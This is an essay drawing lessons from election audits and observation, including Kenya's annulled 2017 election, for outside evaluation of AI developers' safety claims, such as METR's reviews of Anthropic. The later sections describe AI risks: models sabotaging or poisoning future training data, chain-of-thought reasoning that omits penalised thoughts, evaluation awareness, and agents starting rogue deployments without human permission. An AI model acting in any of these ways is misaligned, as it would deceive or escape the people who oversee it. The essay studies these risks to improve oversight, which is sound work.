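# Lessons from election observation for making AI safety claims credible to skeptical publics

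## How election results are checked and what AI developers claim

In election observation, people from outside the electoral authority watch a vote and report publicly on what they saw. Administrators use it alongside public tests of voting machines and audits of the ballots, partly to convince people who wanted a different result. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have a comparable task when they publish safety claims. A safety claim is a statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that it behaves in a certain way, that a safeguard protects it, or that the company followed a stated procedure. These claims are mostly about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of ability available at the time.

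In both fields, the party that knows the most also has an interest in what others believe. Election authorities report on counts they ran themselves, and AI developers vouch for products they want to sell. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (Eldridge, 2018), says elections serve both to choose a winner and to convince the loser and the loser's supporters that they lost. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) assumes that voters, officials, manufacturers and outside parties may all be adversaries. It therefore calls for voting systems to leave evidence that lets any observer check the result without having to trust these parties.

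AI developers also have suspicious readers. In November 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on abilities and safety, for its model Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed one section of a review of the card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2."

### From ballot to certified result

American practice shows roughly where the checks fall, though details vary by state. The Election Assistance Commission's *Communicating Election and Post-Voting Processes Toolkit*, a set of model texts from the federal agency that advises election offices, divides a vote into twelve steps. An early step is the logic-and-accuracy test, in which officials run ballots with a known result through the machines before voting starts, often in public, and check whether the totals match. The test should include every ballot style and every valid or invalid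 choice a voter could make, and officials do not use a machine that fails it.

After people vote, workers confirm that each voter was eligible, move the ballots in sealed containers, and log where each container has been and who handled it. The log is part of the chain of custody, the record showing that evidence was complete and untouched between its creation and its inspection. Scanners then read the ballots. The votes counted at each polling place or by each voting machine go on a signed record called a tally sheet, and officials add up these sheets, or the equivalent computer files, to get a total.

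Outsiders may watch much of this process. An observer is a person or mission that watches an election and reports publicly, and belongs to neither the election authority nor a contestant. A party witness represents a contestant, watches the voting and counting, and may keep a copy of the result. The Election Assistance Commission calls both observers. Its model rules admit one partisan observer to each processing room and forbid phone calls and pictures of individual ballots. In Australian federal elections, where people count most ballots by hand, the candidates' scrutineers attend the count. Anyone in the room can follow a hand count, but when a scanner counts the ballots, they can see only the paper going in and the total coming out.

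The totals that offices release on election night are unofficial. During the canvass, officials reconcile the number of ballots with the number of voters and make sure the total includes every valid vote. A post-election audit checks the reported result against the ballots or other records. According to the commission's *Guide to the Canvass*, the canvass covers eligibility and adherence to procedure, while audits and recounts confirm the tabulation. Finally, officials certify the result. The commission's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026) defines this as attesting that the result is a true and accurate accounting of all votes cast.

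Audits differ considerably in strength. In August 2026, according to the MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, 36 states required a traditional audit, in which officials generally check a set share of machines or precincts by hand, however close the race was. Seven required a risk-limiting audit, which examines randomly drawn paper ballots and caps the chance of leaving a wrong outcome uncorrected at a level called the risk limit. If the risk limit is 5 percent, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of correcting a wrong outcome. People often misread the 5 percent as the chance that the final result is wrong. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) concludes that traditional audits in general give no assurance that anyone would detect a wrong outcome, let alone correct it.

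### Why a certified machine does not settle who won

Officials certify voting machines as well as results. A laboratory tests each voting system against federal guidelines before it goes on sale, but testing alone does not give people a result they can rely on. Ronald Rivest of MIT and John Wack of the National Institute of Standards and Technology explained why in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006), which discussed touchscreen machines that stored each vote only in their own memory. These machines left no independent record to compare with their totals. To believe a total, people had to trust that the programmers wrote the software well, that the laboratory caught their mistakes, that the machine in the polling place ran the version the laboratory tested, and that nobody had tampered with it since.

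The software is too large for anyone to establish all that. Two transposed characters can create a security hole, and Appel and Stark expect 100 to 1,000 bugs in every million lines of code. Windows 7, their example of an operating system inside a voting machine, has fifty million lines. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) notes that computers count well but are poor at producing evidence that they counted correctly.

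More testing of voting systems helps less than one might hope. Rivest and Wack cite a system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to re-run part of the election. Parallel testing, in which officials cast trial votes on some machines during the election, would probably have missed the fault, because nobody would have thought to cast more than 3,000 trial votes on one system. Logic-and-accuracy tests have the same weakness, and on some systems they run different software from the software that counts real votes.

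Confirming that a voting machine is running the right program is also not enough. Hardware can supply an attestation, a signed statement showing which program it is running. Under the 2005 federal guidelines, machines were already supposed to provide ways to validate their software on election day, and Rivest and Wack recommend such checks. But these checks show only that the machine is running the program the laboratory tested, and that program may still have errors.

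Rivest and Wack proposed that elections stop relying on the program. A voting system has software independence if an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The code may contain faults that nobody ever finds, as long as any fault that changes the winner leaves evidence somewhere else. A paper ballot that the voter marks and a scanner counts has this property, since people can count the paper again. Rivest and Wack call the property strong when officials can also use the other record to correct the result, and weak when the record can only expose an error, so a new election is needed. Rivest's later maxim, as Eldridge reports it, was "Verify the outcome, not the equipment." The federal guidelines adopted the principle in 2021, and Louisiana is now the only state that uses electronic voting machines without a paper trail.

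The definition does not specify who detects the error or whom they can convince. Appel and Stark illustrate this problem with ballot-marking devices, touchscreen computers that print a paper ballot for the voter to inspect. In a 2018 Tennessee election with 18 contests on the ballot, 47 percent of voters did not inspect the printout, and the rest looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds. In an experiment where the device was programmed to change one vote on every ballot, 7 percent of voters noticed. If a hacked device altered 5 percent of the votes in one contest and voters caught 7 percent of those changes, 4.65 percent of the votes in that contest would remain altered, and about one voter in 285 would complain. Those voters could not prove that the device had changed their votes, because they might be mistaken or lying, and no sensible official would annul an election on their word.

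Such a system technically meets the definition of software independence, since somebody did detect the error, so Appel and Stark ask for two further properties. A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes an outcome, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, when the outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is. In *A Declaration of Software Independence*, Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) found that the original definition, read literally, admits a system that rejects every result, because it attaches no penalty to false alarms. A check that doubters can use must be able to confirm a correct count as well as detect a wrong one.

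### Evidence-based elections

In *Evidence-Based Elections* (2012), the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner turned these ideas into a standard for the whole election. They argue that an election should find the real winners and produce convincing evidence that it did, or else report that it cannot. Their formula, quoted in the Election Academy's (2012) summary of the paper, is "evidence = auditability + auditing."

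An election is auditable if the voting system creates a trustworthy trail, which in practice means paper ballots. Auditing then takes two steps. A compliance audit checks seals, logs and ballot counts to establish that the trail is complete and accurate enough to show who won. A risk-limiting audit compares the machines' result with the trail. If the compliance audit fails, even a full hand count gives no assurance, according to *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for ballot-by-ballot audits. Appel and Stark add that an audit against a corrupted trail could replace a correct outcome with a wrong one.

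Paper ballots can confirm an election result only if officials keep them secure and check enough of them. In Australia's 2013 Senate election, officials in Western Australia lost 1,370 ballots and discovered the loss only because a close result led to a recount. According to Eldridge, the High Court voided the result and the state voted again the following April. In the 2016 US presidential election, about three quarters of voters used systems with a paper record. Bernhard and colleagues found that no state had rules requiring enough manual checking of the paper to confirm the electronic results, and most of these records went unchecked.

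Stark and Wagner argue that certifying voting equipment raises its price, keeps competitors out and slows improvement, while giving less direct evidence about an outcome than an audit does. If the law required compliance audits and risk-limiting audits instead of certification, they argue, officials would still buy accurate machines, because a more accurate first count means less counting by hand later. Minnesota's 2008 Senate race lends their argument some support. The scanners agreed with the hand recount to 99.99 percent, and that accuracy is on record because people went through the ballots. Jamroga and colleagues would still keep laboratory tests to help elections run smoothly, but would not base confidence in the outcome on them.

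### Trusted and trustworthy

Computer scientists call a component trusted if the security of the whole system depends on it, whether or not it deserves that reliance. They call it trustworthy if there is some assurance that the reliance is well founded. Trust in the everyday sense is the faith that voters have in a result, and they can doubt a result from a trustworthy system or believe one from an untrustworthy system.

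Public trust in a voting system is weak evidence that the system deserves it. Eldridge judges Australia's hand count, which scrutineers watch, to be for the most part secure and accurate. Yet in a survey around the 2016 federal election, about a quarter of respondents believed that fraud occurs "usually" or "always." In the same survey, 61 percent were confident that online voting could keep votes secure and private, with much higher confidence among people who regularly shop or bank online. Appel and Stark hold that no known technology can secure internet voting. Bernhard and colleagues head their list of requirements with a motto from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, "Trustworthiness before trust." That order is sensible, but good evidence may not persuade the quarter who suspect fraud.

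### Four kinds of AI safety claim

Developers' documents mix claims that need different checks, including ability claims, which are about what a model can do. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stated that the model "remains well below" its human researchers and engineers at building AI, and that METR's test findings were consistent with this. METR is an independent evaluator, an outside organization that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices. How much its agreement should persuade a skeptic depends on what the developer let it see. Developers also report abilities that are unwelcome from a safety point of view. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the company's term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a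 person guiding each step. An unwelcome finding is easier to believe than a reassuring one, but this one also advertises a powerful product, and OpenAI both set the threshold and judged that the model had crossed it.

Claims about behavior are harder to test because they cover what a model will do in untried situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case as a numbered argument. One step is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment here means a broad tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. This awareness may change how the model behaves. Readers also have to account for material redacted from the public versions of such reports, and the August report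 includes changes to Anthropic's policy on the scope of redactions.

A safeguard claim is about the barriers around a model. When Anthropic released an earlier model in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a less capable model would answer queries on some sensitive topics, and that this happened on average in under 5 percent of sessions. The figure measures how often the safeguard interrupts customers, but not how many dangerous requests get past it, which a skeptic would want to know. That number matters a good deal because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the widely available Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable.

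Claims about procedure are the closest to what election auditors already check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that the company gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations before settling on the Critical rating, and that the rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release. An outsider with the dated records could check whether those steps took place and in what order, much as a compliance audit checks seals and logs. Some of the record is public in the changelog of the GPT-6 Astra system card, although OpenAI keeps that log itself. On September 22, nearly three weeks after release, the company noted there that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions.

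Election auditors have an agreed definition of the correct result, but outsiders checking an AI developer's safety claims do not, even with full access. The correct outcome of an election is whatever a perfect hand count of intact ballots would show, and winner and loser can agree on that before the audit starts. To assess whether an AI system is safe, someone has to choose the tests, decide what score is worrying and then form a judgment. In the Fable 5.1 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Critics can dispute that rating, but they have no equivalent of a recount to settle the disagreement.

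## International observers in Kenya, 2017

International observers, unlike auditors, don't have the ballots or the right to count them, so the value of their assessment depends on how much the authorities let them see. After Kenya's presidential election in August 2017, several missions praised the parts of the process they had watched. Within a month, the Supreme Court examined the parts they had not watched and annulled the result.

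### How an observation mission works

A mission begins with an invitation from the host country. Often a few experts visit first to decide how large a mission the election needs. ODIHR, the election-observing office of the 57-state Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), followed these steps for the 2022 US midterm elections (ODIHR 2022). Its assessors came in May, a core team of 17 experts started work in Washington in late September, and 40 long-term observers worked around the country from October 4.

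Long-term observers follow the preparations, the campaign and the complaints. Short-term observers come for a few days around the vote and watch the polling and the count. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (2018) sent about 75 members of parliament as short-term observers for the 2018 US midterms.

The Carter Center, an American nonprofit, went to Kenya at the election commission's invitation. According to the Carter Center (2017), six experts worked in Nairobi from April, and six teams of long-term observers went into the field three months before the vote. More than 100 observers from 34 countries took part. On election day they visited 424 of the country's 40,883 polling stations, about 1 percent. Teams also went to 37 of the 290 centers where officials added up each constituency's votes. The African Union's mission, led by former South African president Thabo Mbeki, had 14 long-term and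 90 short-term observers, according to its *Preliminary Statement* (2017).

Missions insist on free movement so that they, not the host, decide which polling stations to visit. Visits to 1 percent of stations can reveal a problem that recurs across regions, but they cannot confirm a national vote total. They are also a poor basis for estimating how common a problem is, unless the mission picks its stations at random.

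The Carter Center publishes a preliminary statement two or three days after the polls, while the result is still news, and a final report several months later. The preliminary statement can come out before officials have finished adding up the votes, as it did in Kenya.

### The 2005 Declaration of Principles

Most of the large missions work under a common set of rules, the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), which the ACE Project, an online library on elections, reproduces in full. Twenty-one organizations endorsed it at first. The number has since grown to 54, according to UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025).

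Under the rules on access, an organization should not set up a mission unless the host guarantees unimpeded access to every stage of the election and to all its technology, including the process for certifying electronic systems. The host may not limit the number of observers, interfere in choosing them, make them sign nondisclosure agreements or retaliate against people who give them information. It must also let them publish their findings without interference. Observers may not certify a technology as acceptable.

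Missions should refuse money and infrastructural support from the government whose election they are observing, and should be ready to disclose their funders. Nobody with a political or economic conflict of interest may be a member. A specialized mission examining one part of an election must state publicly that it draws no conclusion about the whole, and every mission should avoid overemphasizing election day.

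The Declaration gives much less guidance on when to leave. It says organizations should stay away from a clearly undemocratic election if people are likely to read their presence as approval, and that a mission in that position should publicly reject that reading. No clause covers a mission that loses promised access after it arrives. Enforcement is also up to the signatories. One that departs from the rules has to explain why in its public statements and be ready to answer questions from the others.

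### The August vote

Kenya's election system should have let outsiders check the count. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), officials at each polling station counted the ballots in front of party witnesses and filled in a tally sheet, Form 34A. They then entered the figures into an electronic kit, took an image of the sheet, and were supposed to send both at once to the constituency center and the national center. Constituency officials added up the polling-station sheets on a second form, 34B. By law, the commission had to verify the results before declaring a winner and post the sheets online. If it had done so, anyone could have compared the announced totals with the signed sheets, and nobody would have needed to trust the transmission software.

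Kenyans voted on August 8. The next day the heads of nine missions reminded everyone, in the Carter Center's *Communique Following the Post-election Meeting* (2017), that "the electoral process is still ongoing." The main missions gave their first assessments on August 10, before the tallying was finished.

The European Union Election Observation Mission titled its press release *Democratic commitment demonstrated by the people of Kenya* (2017), and its chief observer, the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake, described the election as orderly and calm. The mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2017) was less positive, noting that a troubled reform process had left "very little time" to prepare, given the new technology. At the news conference, Schaake warned that "technology can be no substitute for trust." Reuters titled its footage *No signs of manipulation of Kenya vote* (2017). Devex, a news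 site on international development, also reported that the African Union, the EU and the Carter Center had listed various problems but found no signs of centralized or localized manipulation.

Former US secretary of state John Kerry led the Carter Center's mission with former Senegalese prime minister Aminata Touré. Kerry said the paper count "can give every Kenyan confidence that their vote was properly recorded" if officials followed the procedure "through to the final steps," according to the Nation's *Go to court if aggrieved, Kerry and other observers tell Nasa*. Nasa was the coalition of the opposition candidate, Raila Odinga. Kerry also recalled losing a US presidential election by one state and concluded, in Reuters footage titled *Kerry says Kenya election candidates with complaint 'must follow process'* (2017), that "you have got to get over it and move on." He added that the advice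 was not aimed at one candidate or the other.

Other missions addressed Odinga directly. Simbi Mubako, who headed the observers from a bloc of eastern and southern African states, told Africanews (2017) that they had met Odinga, advised him to take any grievance to court, and told him "to avoid making statements that will destroy the whole process."

### The tally sheets and the servers

On August 11 the commission's chairperson declared that the incumbent, Uhuru Kenyatta, had won with 8,203,290 votes to Odinga's 6,762,224, a margin of about 1.44 million. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya, the commission admitted at the time that it had not received results from 11,883 polling stations. In a letter of August 15 it admitted that it still lacked authentic tally sheets from 5,015 stations, which covered up to 3.5 million votes, more than twice the margin. The chairperson had based the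 declaration on the constituency forms alone.

The commission's lawyers argued that an earlier appeal ruling required it to treat the constituency forms as final, and that the figures sent electronically from polling stations were mere "statistics." The judges disagreed, holding that the ruling barred officials from changing polling-station results but did not excuse anyone from checking them. The commission also blamed poor mobile coverage at about 11,000 stations, but the judges answered that officials could have driven to a place with a signal in a few hours at most.

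Odinga petitioned the court on August 18 and asked to see the commission's computer records. The commission objected that access would endanger the data. On August 28 the court ordered the commission to give read-only access to its servers, with permission to copy. The court's registrar and two court-appointed computing experts were to supervise.

The material the commission supplied was of little use. The commission withheld its internal firewall settings, gave uncertified records of security tests when asked for certified ones, and gave the locations of the polling stations when asked where each electronic kit had been. It handed over the server logs as files already downloaded to a hard disk and refused to disclose where the files came from. The experts agreed with Odinga's side that the commission should have shown that the logs came from its servers, either by letting all parties look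 for themselves or by retrieving the logs in front of their representatives. The commission offered partial live access on the afternoon of August 29, hours before the hearing closed, but nobody could view the logs.

The court called the order "a golden opportunity" for the commission to disprove the hacking claims. Since the commission held the records, the judges put the burden of proof on it and counted its refusal against it. They accepted that either intruders or officials had interfered with the system, or that officials had bungled the transmission, could not verify the data and would not admit it, but they did not determine which. The court also scrutinized the paper forms, and the Carter Center reports that the national results form looked like a photocopy and 56 of 291 constituency forms had no watermark.

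The court annulled the election on September 1 by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days. In the full judgment, released on September 20, the majority found that the election had been "neither transparent nor verifiable." They saw no evidence of unlawful conduct in registration, voting or counting at polling stations, and they did not find that Odinga had won. They also held that the size of Kenyatta's lead did not make up for the lack of verification.

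The two dissenting judges thought this was the wrong test. In *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017), the Supreme Court of Kenya's first, short decision, they pointed out that party witnesses had agreed to the counts at the polling stations and that nobody had shown those counts to be wrong. They argued that a faulty way of sending results should not undo the voters' choice. The objection is serious because the signed sheets and the ballots still existed and could in principle have settled who won. But the constitution gave the court 14 days to hear and decide the case, and the judges complained that this left no time for a recount.

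### The observers' defense

In the Supreme Court of Kenya, the election commission and Kenyatta relied heavily on the observers' interim reports as evidence that the election was free and fair. Justice Jackton Ojwang, one of the dissenters, found the reports persuasive and wrote that the process had "all the vital features of merit, as all the observers publicly acknowledge." The majority gave them no weight on the point in dispute. It noted that almost none of the observers had looked into what happened after the count at the polling stations, so their reports could not authenticate the transmission or declaration of results.

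The missions replied that they had never claimed otherwise. The EU Election Observation Mission (2017) explained on September 14 that its August statement had covered "findings up to and including the counting of ballots." Schaake denied having declared the election free and fair and said the statement had concerned election day (Wanjohi, 2017). The Carter Center said that it had called the electronic transmission unreliable on August 10 and that its leaders had discussed those concerns publicly. On August 17, a day before the petition deadline, it had also pressed the commission to finish posting the tally sheets so that candidates could check the results.

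The written record largely supports this defense. The missions judged voting day, noted that the process was unfinished and told the losers to go to court, which proved to be the only body that could order the servers opened. The spoken remarks are harder to defend. Kerry's "Get over it and move on" is advice for someone who has lost, but he gave it before anyone had declared a result. The Carter Center also had relevant evidence. Only 30 percent of its teams at the constituency centers saw officials receive scanned sheets from every polling station in the constituency, a figure it published in October, after the annulment.

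Schaake later said that observers "did not have access to the backend of the system," according to a highly critical account in The Elephant, a Kenyan magazine. The Declaration makes access to all election technology a condition for sending a mission. If Schaake was right, either the missions went ahead without a guarantee of that access, or the commission did not honor the guarantee.

Odinga's court victory did not lead to an election both sides accepted. Kenyatta called the judges crooks. The commission promised observers and parties access to its servers and logs for the new vote on October 26, but the EU mission's *Dangerous political stand-off, uncontested election and assaults on institutions damage Kenya's democracy* (2017) described that vote as uncontested. At least 92 people died in clashes over the August result and in later protests, according to KSL's *Carter Center says Kenya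 polls were a setback for democracy*. In January 2018, Schaake presented the EU's final report from Brussels because plans to present it in Nairobi had been frustrated, according to The EastAfrican's *EU observers report on Kenya polls cites bribery, use of State resources* (2018).

### Lenient monitors and zombie monitors

Observers sometimes approve elections they know to be bad, which is puzzling because they have little to offer besides their credibility. The political scientist Judith Kelley examined why in *D-Minus Elections* (2009), a statistical study of many missions' verdicts. She found that endorsements depended on the quality of the election, but that among elections with similar irregularities they also varied with the interests of the monitors' member states or donors, a wish to encourage democracy, and worry about violence.

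Outside interests and fear of violence could both have influenced the missions in Kenya. Several missions came from intergovernmental bodies to which Kenya belonged, and the country had been through deadly violence after its 2007 election. Explaining the advice to Odinga, Mubako spoke of a need for peace as well as for "electoral justice." A losing candidate has reason to ask whether a mission that calls for calm is also reporting everything it saw, though none of this proves that the missions softened their findings.

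Kelley's monitors were mostly trying to do the job, but some groups are not. Researchers call low-quality groups that turn up at flawed elections and endorse them "zombie" monitors. In *Zombies Ahead*, the political scientists Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather found that the number of high-quality monitoring organizations had leveled off while the number of low-quality ones kept growing. They argue that these groups not only give false endorsements but also undermine the standing of serious monitors. A government can quote the friendly mission against the critical one, and most voters have no easy way to tell which one is serious.

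Russia appears to be trying to organize this kind of endorsement. Hansen's commentary *No Watchdogs Allowed* (2026) describes an association of election experts that Moscow set up in April 2026, backed by Russia's presidential administration, foreign ministry and election commission. The association recruits and deploys observers and publishes findings. According to Hansen, the governments involved use it to endorse one another's elections, and Russia invited it to observe the Russian parliamentary vote in September.

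### Observers come only by invitation

A government that does not want a critical report can choose not to invite anyone who might write one. In the Copenhagen Document of 1990, all OSCE states committed to inviting observers from the others, but nobody can force them to. Governments can also refuse less openly. Hansen notes that Georgia invited ODIHR less than a month before its 2025 local elections, which ODIHR considered too late for credible observation, and that accreditation delays ended a mission to Tajikistan the same year.

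The United States did not invite the OSCE to observe its November 2026 midterm elections. ODIHR (2026) confirmed this on September 23 and called the decision regrettable and out of line with the Copenhagen commitment. The OSCE had observed 12 federal elections in the country since 2002, and this was the first time in that period that it was not invited. ODIHR's director, Maria Telalian, said that observation "is not a judgment on a country or its institutions." *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (Heilprin, 2026) quotes the spokesperson Lauren Bis as saying that American elections would be "administered, participated in, and observed by American citizens."

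Citizens can observe elections well, and the Declaration supports their right to do so, but many of the observers admitted in the United States represent a party. Nearly every state admits partisan observers to all stages, while only a little over half give nonpartisan observers the same right, according to Levine and Davis-Roberts in *How More Robust Election Observation Could Help Save U.S. Elections*, a guide from before the 2022 midterms. International observers have not had full access either, even with a federal invitation. ODIHR (2018) found explicit restrictions on international observers at the polls in 18 states, and several state authorities declined to meet its team.

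### When an observer is worth believing

For a doubter, the most important rule is the one that gives observers access to the disputed evidence. In Kenya that evidence was the polling-station sheets and the server logs, and more observers at polling stations would not have helped. The records also have to come straight from the source, because a hard disk of unknown origin has no chain of custody. Where party witnesses hold their own signed copies of the sheets, as Venezuela's opposition did in 2024, outsiders can compare them with the official record even if the electoral authority refuses access to its servers.

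Observers also need to understand the technology they are examining. Levine and Davis-Roberts report that several long-term observers on the OSCE's 2016 mission to the United States had trouble fully understanding electronic poll books, touchscreen voting machines and scanners. Such a mission could have full access to a server and still miss a fault.

The rules on funding, membership and publication make it harder for the host to buy or edit a verdict. They do less about the leniency that Kelley found, because an observer who is independent of the host may still fear a riot or want to please donors. Missions can make such leniency easier to spot by publishing which places they visited, what they asked for, what officials refused and who funded them.

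Finally, a mission should match its verdict to what it has checked. If it has watched only the voting, it should say so as clearly in its headline and spoken remarks as in the detailed text, and it should not judge the result until the tally sheets are public. It should also announce before the vote whether it will withhold its assessment or leave if officials deny it access. Otherwise an authority can welcome observers to the polling stations, receive their praise two days later, and only then refuse to open its records.

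## Independent evaluators inside AI companies, 2025–2026

Kenya's election commission never properly opened its server logs to outsiders, even after the Supreme Court ordered it to. AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their own models, and outsiders usually see it only if the company agrees. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reached several agreements with Anthropic for this kind of access and has published many of their terms. In 2025 its staff read documents and sent questions. By October 2026 six of them had company laptops and office space, but their freedom to publish what they found had not grown as quickly as their access.

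### The sabotage review of October 2025

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that sabotage risk was very low, though not negligible, for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

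METR's reviewers read the unredacted report, a critique of it by a separate Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behavior. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their judgment depended on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

To test those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR managed to interview only one employee before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on the company's answers.

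One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be doubtful. Developers watch for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalizes certain thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes the chain of thought less informative. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

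An outsider's question therefore made the report more accurate. But Anthropic found the problem in its own records, and if it had repeated its first answer, METR would have had little evidence to dispute it. METR also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a mutual nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR considered the review reasonable and understood informally that it was meant to catch confidential information, not to approve conclusions. An informal understanding gives an evaluator little protection if its findings are unfavorable to the company.

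Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its report. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance. Readers who cannot see the missing passages can learn something from this assessment, but they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of the original points. Readers got a better report, but they could not see how weak the company's first case had been.

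### A conclusion without adequate evidence

METR handled revisions differently the next year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published a separate review for each of two versions of Anthropic's text and explained how the reviews differed. It did the same in May for one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and recommended that people read the review of the original version.

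That section dealt with the risk that AI would automate research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of Opus 4.6. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

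METR had access to more information than the public did. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared an internal review of the report, the survey questions and some results from its internal monitoring for signs of faster research. METR also used material from its March review, including a copy of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report with five passages that the public version left out.

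METR said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Stark and Wagner's standard for elections requires convincing evidence as well as the right winner, so it allows for this kind of verdict. METR likewise judged the truth of the safety claim separately from the quality of the developer's evidence, which is more useful to a doubter than a single statement of agreement. However, this distinction is easily lost in retelling, because a company could truthfully report only that METR agreed with its conclusion.

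### Four companies and a silent exit

On May 19, 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

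Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and a wide range of unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but did not need their approval. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

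METR acknowledged that a company could leave the pilot at any point, for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until the company had approved the release of any unpublished information about itself. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four that stayed joined and then left after seeing its private report.

Election authorities rarely have this option. ODIHR announced publicly that the United States had not invited it in 2026, so voters could draw their own conclusions. A company that exits silently denies the public that information, and companies with bad results would be the most tempted to do so.

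Companies could also redact or anonymize any unpublished information about themselves. METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says this affected both the study's design and smaller decisions, such as how hard to push back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment." It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. Leaving out a claim one cannot defend is ordinary editorial caution, but an organization that needs to be invited back also has a reason to judge solid, unflattering claims not relevant enough. Kelley found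 a similar pressure among election monitors.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits, and calls for clearer standards on what future assessors and the public should see.

### Employee-like access

During the summer of 2026, most outside testing still happened at the end of development. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text in Anthropic's system card.

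*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that such late tests miss too much. A model may do damage inside the company long before its release, and the danger often depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Evaluation awareness can also distort test results. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this, since it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but an outsider who sees only the finished model cannot check what happened during training.

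Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, named METR as the first team to receive it. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions."

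*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, summarizes the terms set out in the announcement. Six METR researchers received laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The company encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It gave up any right to veto publication, but could require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it did not reveal what was missing.

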